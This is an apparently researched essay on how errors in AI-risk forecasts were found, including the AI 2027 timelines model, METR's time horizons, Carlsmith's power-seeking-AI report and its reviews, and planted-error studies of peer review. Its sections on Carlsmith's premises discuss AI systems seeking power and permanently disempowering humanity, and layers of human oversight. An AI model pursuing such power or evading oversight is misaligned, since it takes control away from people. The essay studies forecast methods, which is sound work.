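Let T0 be the time the first doubling takes and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The time needed for n doublings is:

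T0 + T0(1 − α) + T0(1 − α)² + … + T0(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = (T0/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

In the model, T0 is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, so n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T0/α, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and a curve that starts in April 2025 reaches infinity at the beginning of 2029. The starting horizon does not appear in T0/α, so that date is the same whatever AI can do today.

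Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after t months:

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 45 months the number in brackets is negative, and the formula stops making sense. titotal entered a date in 2030 and got "-2542 - 11372i", where i is the square root of minus one. titotal acknowledged that this alone does not make the curve wrong, because an approximation can work for a few years and break down later, but thought that such an odd curve needed good evidence.

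Lifland's target of ten years means working years of 2,000 hours, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double about 16.3 times, which takes 36.9 months. Now suppose AI could only manage tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, roughly the time light takes to cross a living room. Such an AI could do essentially nothing, and its starting horizon would be 60 billion times shorter. Reaching ten years would then take about 52.1 doublings, but under the model these take only 44.8 months, about eight months more than when starting from 15 minutes.

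The same calculation for other values of α shows where the problem comes from:

| How much less time each doubling takes | Months to ten years, from 15 minutes | Months to ten years, from 15 nanoseconds | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73.3 | 234.4 | Never |
| 5% | 51.0 | 83.8 | 90 |
| 10% | 36.9 | 44.8 | 45 |
| 15% | 27.9 | 30.0 | 30 |

With exponential growth, the nanosecond start delays the forecast date by more than 13 years. With α at the model's 10%, the target also makes little difference. Jurkovic's required horizon of 1.5 months is one eightieth of Lifland's, yet the curve reaches it just 7.7 months sooner. Changing α from 10% to 5% has a bigger effect than changing the start or the target, and titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed it at 10% in every run without explaining why. Lifland soon let α vary, and the median moved by only about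 a month, presumably because the high and low values largely cancelled out.

### Testing the whole simulation

The complete model is less extreme than this curve because fewer than half of its runs use it. titotal got the idea for a closer look from a Reddit user, mambo-12345, who had put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation. With that input, the median arrival of a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Some runs draw a doubling time of 2.5 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 25 months, and the assumed research speed-up makes the date even earlier.

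Peter Johnson told the authors on LessWrong that he had found similar results and that the model was almost entirely insensitive to what AI can do now. Lifland replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 looked very different to him. That difference shows that "almost entirely" was too strong. Another commenter then asked whether it was reasonable to give a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year if current AI had a 15-nanosecond horizon. Lifland changed his mind and agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

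Someone can run the code, suspect the right part of it and still miss the problem. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strange the curve was. Hundreds of people had also seen drafts of *AI 2027* before it came out.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers the nanosecond test by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On a superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so a weaker AI belongs further back, where doublings are slower. With that adjustment, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its first doubling and 159 years to reach 15 minutes, which is no longer absurdly fast.

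This is a reasonable way to use the curve, but the original program did not do it, and the omission also matters for ordinary inputs. If AI in 2025 had only been capable of 3-minute tasks, changing the horizon alone would delay Lifland's ten-year target by 1.8 months, while moving back along the curve, as recommended, would delay it by 12.5 months.

### Running the model backwards

titotal made a backcast (a projection into the past) of the model's "progress multiplier", which measures how much faster AI research goes because researchers use AI. The multiplier started at about 1.1 in 2025 and rose as AI approached the level of a superhuman coder. In the backcast, it was about 0.6 in 2022.

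A multiplier below 1 means that AI tools were slowing research down. Jurkovic estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster. titotal also wrote that current progress in the backcast was 66% faster than in 2022. Going from 0.6 to 1.1 is an increase of 83%, so titotal may have rounded the 0.6, but the backcast contradicts Jurkovic's estimate either way.

titotal blamed a badly chosen equation. The AI Futures Project later traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had wanted the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, since that part is AI's contribution. The code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, including the 1 that stands for human researchers working unaided. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the values halfway through were:

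- Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- In the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

A commenter on LessWrong had suggested much the same remedy, separating human-driven progress from AI-driven progress and letting only the AI part grow exponentially. The bug had made research speed up too much on the way to a superhuman coder. Fixing it pushed Lifland's median forecast later by nine months.

titotal had also run the time horizons backwards and found that the superexponential curve, combined with the research speed-ups, fitted METR's past data badly. After the bug fix it fitted much better and the exponential one fitted worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since nobody there had tried a backcast before publication. Had they done so, they would probably have found the bug themselves.

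### Tracing results back to the code

The more complicated model begins by forecasting when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. *Timelines Forecast* fits a curve to past scores and finds that this should happen in 2026. titotal searched the code and found that the simulation did not use this curve. It used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026.

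At first titotal called this a falsehood and said the write-up omitted the ranges. The authors pointed to a table that listed them, and titotal apologised and withdrew the accusation, but still thought readers would assume the fitted curve was used to produce the result. The authors clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

titotal also refitted the RE-Bench curve without the authors' assumption about the highest possible score. The new fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving, at a score of about 0.5. Lifland had good reason to reject that, because existing solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0. titotal did not believe it either, and was making the point that the data could not show where the curve would level off.

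The *AI 2027* website showed METR's data beside a steeply rising curve, with a caption that described each doubling of the time horizon as 15% easier than the last. The model used 10%. When titotal asked about the difference, Lifland confirmed that the curve did not come from the model and was only meant to give a rough idea of it. The graph also put one AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15. Months later, the authors found that the curve did not match its caption either, because a coding mistake had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier.

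Before anyone cleared this up, Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted newly released AI systems on versions of the graph and reported that the results supported the forecast. The AI Futures Project said in its defence that the real model predicted slower growth during 2025, so the new results would have looked even better beside it. That may be true, but readers couldn't have known it, because they were comparing the data with a curve the model hadn't produced.

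### What the authors accepted and disputed

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied to titotal in a comment. They admitted several mistakes, paid a $500 bounty and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later edited that sentence to say that the resulting changes might plausibly do so.

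They gave up one of their arguments for superexponential growth, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against superexponential growth. If companies released older models seven months after training and release newer ones after one month, the release dates bunch together, and progress looks faster than it was.

The forecasters continued to defend superexponential growth, and by December 2025 they thought they should have given it more than a 45% chance. They argued that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time must eventually be superexponential. They also argued that very long tasks mostly require planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills on one long task should improve at many others.

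titotal doubted that the skills needed for a one-year job are so similar to those for a one-week job, especially for an AI that learns from examples, since there are far more examples of short tasks. In a later comment, titotal pointed out that the curve would carry AI from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies could hardly obtain much more data or computing power in that time.

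This dispute is about inputs. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody can check how hard it is to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks. Lifland tried to estimate α by judging the difficulty of tasks of different lengths and then working out what his judgments implied. He got about 7% when he compared hours with weeks and about 30% when he compared weeks with years.

Past data can't show which growth curve is right either. METR's graph had only 11 data points when titotal wrote. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and found the fits almost indistinguishable. Yet one curve's time horizon reached infinity by 2030, when the other's was only a few months. Six interpretations of the same data put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique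 and said it would have fit on its own blog.

The two sides disagreed about whether to publish such a model. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model that had neither strong theory nor a good match with past data. The forecasters replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the exchange as an example of how a model becomes less wrong.

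### How the forecasts moved afterwards

The simpler model's median went through two rounds of changes:

| Version | Lifland's median | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | Improvements that Johnson suggested or inspired |
| Speed-up bug fixed | November 2029 | titotal's backcast |

The median moved by 27 months in total, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Bugs in the code accounted for only nine of the 27 months. The largest part of the May revision, about 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, which make each further software advance harder to find. The new assumption was more defensible, but an informed person could have preferred a different one.

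The forecasters' personal medians moved too, for a mixture of reasons. These are their dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

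Lifland attributed his change in July 2025 to corrections to the model and new evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He did not say how much each contributed to the two-year change. In November, Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, while Lifland was responding to early results from a replacement model.

The group published that model at the end of December 2025. It simulates progress from 2012 onwards, so every run includes a backcast. It forecasts the "automated coder" from the first section, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Any difference between a forecast made in April 2025 and one made in 2026 therefore partly reflects the change of milestone, as well as any change in the group's expectations.

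By then the group had also raised its central estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. In a footnote to the December response, the group compared the 15-minute starting horizon with GPT-5's 26 minutes on 7 August 2025. It counted 3.2 months from 1 April, when the forecasting model came out, and got a doubling time of about 4 months. The gap is actually 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The error doesn't seem to have affected the forecast, since the group said this comparison was not the main reason for the revision.

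Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts in April 2026 and again in the middle of the year. In the second update, they reported that their forecasts had become slightly earlier overall. They had added two ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They had also replaced an approximation that made some predictions too early, which moved those predictions later. They now stated explicitly that their dates assumed no government or company would deliberately slow AI down.

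Kokotajlo was more confident because the estimates from time horizons, programmer speed-up and revenue gave roughly the same date. But he had supplied the main inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views. Agreement between three estimates is weaker evidence when one person's outlook could have influenced them all.

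According to the latest update, the hurried one from November 2026 discussed in the first section, AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027.

### A mistake in METR's time horizons

The time horizons in these forecasts come from a statistical model that also contained a mistake. METR gives an AI system about 230 tasks and records how often it succeeds. It then fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of success, which falls from near certainty on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The fit has two adjustable numbers, which set this crossing point and how steeply the curve falls.

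METR's code also penalised steep curves. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting random quirks in the data, but this one made every curve too shallow. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. With METR's formula and a steepness of 1, its 50% horizon is 4 hours. If the penalty reduces the steepness to 0.8 and the curve still passes through 80% at one hour, the horizon rises to 5.7 hours.

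The mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones, so progress looked a little faster than it was. It also generally lowered 80% horizons. METR's correction on 3 March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, so the old figures had been up to 25% too high.

In its explanation, METR doesn't credit anyone with finding the mistake, so the case isn't evidence that either outside readers or METR's own staff are better at catching errors. METR did report that an outside reader, Gus Hamilton, had fitted its data with a Weibull survival curve, which statisticians often use to model how long something lasts before it fails. METR tested Hamilton's curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and it did about as well as METR's own curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the system with the longest 50% horizon in March 2026, the Weibull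 curve gave a horizon of about 11 hours, compared with METR's 12. This was a useful check on METR's choice of curve, but it didn't correct an error.

In an altered-input test of its own, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the system's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original data, Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and METR's curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which pushed the 50% point further out. Removing the publicly available tasks also reduced the horizon, to just over 7 hours.

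These differences are larger than the regularisation mistake, and METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty. The true 50% horizon could often be half or double the published figure. A 20% cut in the current horizon is about a third of a doubling, which delays a forecast like Lifland's by roughly six weeks if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months.

### Progress since the corrections

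The speed-up bug was a good reason to distrust the August 2027 median, but it did not show that the date was wrong. When Lifland and colleagues compared *AI 2027* with events in mid-2026, they found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. Even allowing for the slightly easier milestone, that is close to the faulty model's median and more than two years before the corrected one.

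Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, and the answer depends on which measures they included. They also recorded clear misses. They saw no sign, for example, that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario had imagined by then. But Todd's March 2025 projections had also turned out too slow.

None of this shows that the superexponential curve is right. Before any research speed-ups are included, it gives an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 47 minutes for 20 March 2026, while exponential growth gives about 1 hour 30 minutes. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6, on a later version of its tasks, was about 1 hour 10 minutes. That is lower than both, but other reasonable ways of fitting METR's data can double an 80% horizon, so a year of progress could not show which curve was right. The curves separate clearly only later. By April 2028, three years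 after the start, the exponential curve gives a horizon of 64 hours and the superexponential curve about five working years.

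## What invited reviewers and judges caught

The readers in the last four sections checked documents without being asked. Some of those documents also went to invited reviewers or prize judges, so we can compare what the two groups found. Carlsmith's report has the fullest record. His employer, Open Philanthropy, asked for reviews of the draft, and he published twelve of them, some with his replies.

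### Twelve reviews of six premises

The reviewers included four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), Nate Soares of MIRI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*. Two reviewers stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but did not want it published in this form.

The reviewers' probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median was about 3% and the arithmetic mean about 17%, so the reviews did not show whether Carlsmith's 5% was too high or too low, but they did show where people disagreed. The table leaves out Soares, who used a version with three premises, and an anonymous reviewer whose answers were unclear. Its last two columns give medians from a later exercise with superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction.

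| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to 90% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% to 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 30% | 25% |
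| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to 65% | 0.3% | 1% |

Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because of two answers, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. If both were 40%, Carlsmith's estimate for each, the total would be about 0.7%.

Soares raised the multiple-stage fallacy near the start of *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Bensinger had already raised it in the public thread, but Soares also gave his own numbers for the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, replacing 65%, 35% and 20% with 85%, 95% and 95%. They differ most on the last number, the chance that misaligned systems go on to disempower humanity. Changing only that number raises Carlsmith's product from 4.6% to 21.6%, while changing only the first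 raises it to 6%. Soares thought his own product, 77%, was probably a bit low, partly because he had worked quickly and not allowed properly for the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

Kokotajlo also worried about the stages. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. That is not necessarily a mistake, because reviewers did not have to calculate the overall figure from the premises. Lifland thought the premises missed some scenarios, such as companies deploying dangerous systems that do not even look attractive. He also objected that the report asked how a catastrophe might happen rather than what would have to go right for humanity to become safe, which he thought lowered everyone's estimates.

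The reviewers came closer than the commenters to naming a common cause. Five reviewers discussed warning shots, which are early accidents serious enough to make people act. A warning shot could make several premises less likely at once, since it might frighten companies into building safer systems and governments into shutting down dangerous ones. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wanted a separate premise for warning shots, and Kokotajlo thought a lot of the optimism depended on them.

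The main objections in Carlsmith's summary are about inputs, definitions and missing scenarios, and none concerns a faulty calculation. Carlsmith also noted that one of the anonymous reviewers might have misunderstood the last premise.

In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger repeated a claim he first made in 2017, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations saw more than a 10% chance of a permanent disaster from unsolved technical problems. Another reader doubted it and offered to bet. Unlike the reviews, this exchange led to new data, the survey of 117 people described earlier. The survey's median answer of 20% does not show whether 80% of the researchers were above 10%, but it gave both sides some evidence to argue about.

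### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy then funded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report. Twenty-one of them worked separately in September 2022. They were later joined by some colleagues and moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another. The group gave its final answers in May 2023.

The superforecasters thought dangerous AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, but they expected people to contain it. Multiplying their final medians gives 42% for premises 1 to 3, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and 0.5% for premises 4 to 6, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The overall estimates of 1% and 5% don't show this difference.

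The last premise is partly ethical. Someone could think that AI will permanently take power from humans and still doubt that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%.

The six final medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median overall answer was 1%. In the first round, the product was larger than the overall median, at 0.9% versus 0.3%. Neither gap is an error in itself, because the middle answer to each question usually comes from a different person.

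Some individual answers are harder to explain. One superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to 0.007%, yet the same person put the overall risk at 5%, about 700 times as high. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but that person put the overall risk at 15%. These two may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that bypass the premises. Such routes cannot explain why a third forecaster gave 12% overall when their six answers multiply to 16%. If all six premises are true, the catastrophe has happened, so the overall probability cannot be lower than the product.

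The survey did include a question about this kind of problem, which the first reviewers had not received. It described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying the premises gave a very different answer from estimating the total directly. This test takes little effort, and Bates's survey also had a version of it.

Carlsmith also checked the reviewers' data. One forecaster had given two sets of answers for two definitions of a key term, which distorted the medians, so Carlsmith averaged the two sets. Another forecaster's answers were recorded in the spreadsheet as 0.01% in several places where the written review implied a different figure. Carlsmith corrected those entries after talking to Good Judgment.

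He did not move far towards the superforecasters' total. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

His forum post about the exercise attracted only three comments. One was an automatically generated summary, which said the superforecasters had given a lower probability than Carlsmith to the premise about the difficulty of building safe AI. A reader pointed out that their probability was higher.

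### Prizes for essays with known problems

Open Philanthropy's judges had a different job from its reviewers. The *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) gave 67% of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and 33% for clarifying the concepts involved. Entrants could attach a spreadsheet but got no marks for correct calculations. Under the rules, long essays might also score lower because judges could find them harder to engage with.

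The judges were Open Philanthropy employees and contractors. The rules refer to two rounds of judging but describe three. One or two judges would first remove entries that were not serious, up to four would then choose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight would pick the six winners.

The contest had 135 entries. Bates's essay won a third prize of $25,000, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes won a second prize of $37,500, although its summary contains an average lower than its own minimum. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-stage forecast did not win a prize.

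Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. They had liked some entries for their clear arguments despite rejecting the conclusions. He added that a different panel might reasonably have chosen other winners. The announcement has no comment on Bates's calculations, so we can't tell whether the judges missed the problems with the 1.6% figure or noticed them and valued the essay anyway.

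Before the contest, the judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. Schukraft later told a reader that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". Some readers had assumed otherwise because most of the winning entries argued that the risk was lower than Open Philanthropy believed. One was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be growing less worried just as the problem became urgent.

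Open Philanthropy had considered inviting outside judges. Schukraft explained that the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and that an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. That is a sensible way to run such a contest, but an outside statistician would have been more useful for checking Bates's averages.

The copy of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on the funder's website does not answer the objections from the thread, but it describes a check that uses the commissioned reviews. Bates took the probabilities from Carlsmith and the ten reviews available at the time, mixed different people's answers at random, and again found that low-risk results were far more common than high-risk ones. Bates concluded that the result was not due to the survey. But if the reviewers' answers were correlated, mixing them at random would repeat the fault in the method,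 so the check would not reveal it.

The published reviews show that reviewers' answers to the six questions were correlated. Nine reviewers gave a clear answer to all six. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying the averages, which is equivalent to mixing the reviewers' answers at random, gives 5.6%. Without Kokotajlo, the most worried of the nine, the figures still differ, at 7.1% and 4.0%. A judge or anyone in the thread could have done this in a few minutes with a calculator.

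### What *AI 2027*'s early readers saw

Many readers of the *AI 2027* drafts left detailed comments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the review process the most intense he had seen for a big writing project. When another user asked whether any of those readers had noticed that the timelines model was insensitive to its starting point, one of the authors replied that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms.

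The authors had sent the description of the model to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but they thought almost none of them had looked at it. They also asked a few people to review the forecasts specifically, most notably forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who then became co-authors. The authors mainly wanted estimates for the model's inputs and did not ask for feedback on its structure. The forecasters still much preferred the more complicated model to the simple one that later caused most of the problems.

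The large number of early readers is therefore weak evidence that the model was sound. The authors estimated that they had put about 5% as much effort into the model as into the scenario, and their early readers seem to have divided their attention similarly. After publication, readers became interested in the model, which the early reviewers had skipped, because it seemed to support the dramatic date.

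The authors themselves noticed that the story's date no longer matched Kokotajlo's forecast. They had set the story in 2027 because that was his median for AGI when they began, but later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. They considered shifting the story by a year but decided that it would take too long and change little, so they explained the difference in a footnote. Many readers still took 2027 as the authors' central forecast.

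### A refereed argument and its critic

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne published their account of four layers of protection in the first volume of *Philosophy of AI* in 2025. They wrote that each layer faced challenges structurally independent of those facing the others. Their multiplication does not depend on that claim, because their probabilities are conditional. Grossi accepted the formula but questioned the 50% figure for the last layer, human oversight of AI.

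His correction also has a gap. Suppose there are 100 futures with extremely powerful AI, and in 50 of them, the dangerous ones, the AI doesn't share our goals. Suppose also that oversight works in 50 of the 100, and that in 25 of those it relies on well-behaved AI. Those 25 successes can't occur in the dangerous futures. If the other 25 are split evenly between the dangerous futures and the rest, oversight works in 12.5 of the 50 dangerous futures, or 25%. This is Grossi's figure, and it raises the total risk from 6.25% to 9.4%.

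But Grossi also says that these other methods are what the original paper means by oversight, and the paper's definitions make oversight incompatible with AI that shares our goals. On that reading, all 25 successes belong in the dangerous half, so oversight works in 25 of those 50 futures and the total is again 6.25%. AI overseeing AI is still a good reason to doubt the 50% figure, but the argument does not show that it should be 75%.

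Grossi then divided oversight into three kinds, one of which depends on a ban on the research, and got 10.4%. The answer therefore changes with the number of kinds someone lists. He found the same weakness in the original paper's suggested extra layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving that layer a 50% chance of failing cuts the total to 3.1%, but treating it as four unknown stories, each with a 50% chance, cuts it to 0.39%. This dependence on how the stories are divided is his strongest point, and it also counts against his own correction.

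His paper also says that multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 should give "a 0.25% probability", but the answer is 25%. The error is in an analogy about rescue boats and does not affect the argument.

Referees may have improved the original paper before it appeared, but readers can't see what changes the referees requested. Editors also let through Armstrong and Sotala's misread column. With commissioned reviews like Carlsmith's, readers can at least see which parts each reviewer examined.

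### Documents that had both kinds of review

| Document | What invited reviewers or judges found | What public readers found | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | Twelve reviews by July 2023, and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023: disagreements about each premise, missing scenarios, the role of warning shots | 2021: a suspicion that 5% was too low, and a general warning about common causes | His overall estimate rose above 10% by May 2022, for reasons he did not give. The six probabilities stayed the same. |
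| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | 2023: a third prize, with no published comment on the calculations | From 2022: an unsuitable average, correlated answers, heavy dependence on a few low answers | Bates clarified the wording on the forum. The 1.6% headline stayed. |
| *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | 2023: a second prize, with no published comment on the calculations | From 2023: other possible reference classes, but not the impossible averages | The impossible averages are still in the summary. |
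| *AI 2027*'s timelines model | Before April 2025: estimates of the inputs, but none of titotal's criticisms | May and June 2025: insensitivity to the starting point, and a backcast that exposed a bug | The simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, partly because of better assumptions. |

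## How often reviewers and readers find errors

Nobody appears to have measured what share of errors comment threads on AI risk catch. A list of successful catches can't be used to estimate this detection rate, because it leaves out the errors nobody found. Suppose 100 posts each contain one serious mistake, and readers find ten of them. A list of those catches would have ten entries. It would also have ten entries if there had been only 12 mistakes to find, so the list is as consistent with a detection rate of 10% as with one of 83%.

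The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has collected examples that suggest the opposite. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he listed forum posts in which he had found reasoning errors, and warned readers not to rely on high karma as a sign of good reasoning. He didn't think anyone else was likely to have made his points, except in the weakest cases. But he chose the examples himself, so we can't calculate a rate from them either.

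To measure a detection rate, a researcher has to know which errors a text contains. The surest way is to plant them.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight on average. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none. The researchers had hidden the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither made a difference.

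Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, the researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and 418 to 522 reviewers examined each paper. The average reviewer found 2.6 to about 3 of the major errors, or roughly 30%.

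These are rates for one reviewer, and journals usually ask several. Three reviewers who each had an independent 25% chance of reporting an error would catch it 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). But if all three reported only the same two obvious errors out of eight, together they would still catch only 25%. The averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

These figures may also understate how many errors reviewers noticed, because someone who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the rest. The planted errors were weaknesses in medical research, which may be easier or harder to spot than a wrong average in a risk model.

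Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors, while emails reminding them to use a checklist probably do little to make papers report their methods more completely. Giving reviewers a narrower task seems more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each assessed one trial report with an online tool that took them through nine specific points. They judged an average of 6.39 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review, which didn't use the tool. The nine points covered whether the trial was properly reported, not whether its results were right.

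### Sending the same paper to two committees

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice tested whether two sets of reviewers would reach the same verdict on a paper. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, describe the first test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers in the final count, or 25.9%.

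The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the test with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35.1%. The 23% counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 26.6%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

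Most of this disagreement was probably about taste. When the organisers asked committee members about the split decisions, almost half of the responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. Sometimes, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers considered the flaws in four papers fatal, so the conference rejected them even though one committee had accepted them. Reviewers also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common.

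The review form is another reason not to assume that a refereed calculation is right. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and only a 5 meant that they had checked the mathematics carefully. The description of a 3, "fairly confident", included the words "Math/other details were not carefully checked".

### False claims planted in Wikipedia

Magnus (2008), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, tested self-selected readers instead of invited ones. Magnus inserted short invented claims into articles about philosophers and checked them after 48 hours. Of the 36 claims listed in the raw data (*Fibs in the Wikipedia*), editors had removed 15 and marked another three as needing a citation. The other 18 were still there.

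Half is a higher rate than the *BMJ* reviewers achieved, but the catches were not independent. Three editors made nine of the 15 removals, largely because an editor who found one fabrication then checked what else had come from the same source. If those three had not been active that day, the rate could have been much lower.

Editors made almost all their catches early, dealing with 16 of the claims within nine hours. Of the 20 that remained, they caught only two in the next 39 hours. One surviving claim was that David Hume had wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol. It was easy to doubt, but nobody had been looking. About 52 hours after Magnus added it, a vandal filled part of the article with obscene nonsense, and the editor who cleaned that up flagged the wrestling claim two minutes later.

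Anderson (2008) reported in *48 Hours on Wikipedia* that corrections took about twice as long on articles that weren't high-profile. Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", even though the community of editors had changed a good deal by then.

A Wikipedia editor can delete a suspicious sentence simply because it has no source, but a reader who suspects an error in a risk model has to work out the correct equation and persuade the author to change it. So 50% may be optimistic for subtle errors in a forum post.

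Errors that survive the first few days can last a long time. A study reported in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper about Wikipedia, found that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Errors can remain even after experts have exposed them. Wikipedia editors took a median of nearly four years to deal with citations of retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

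### Public comments on published papers

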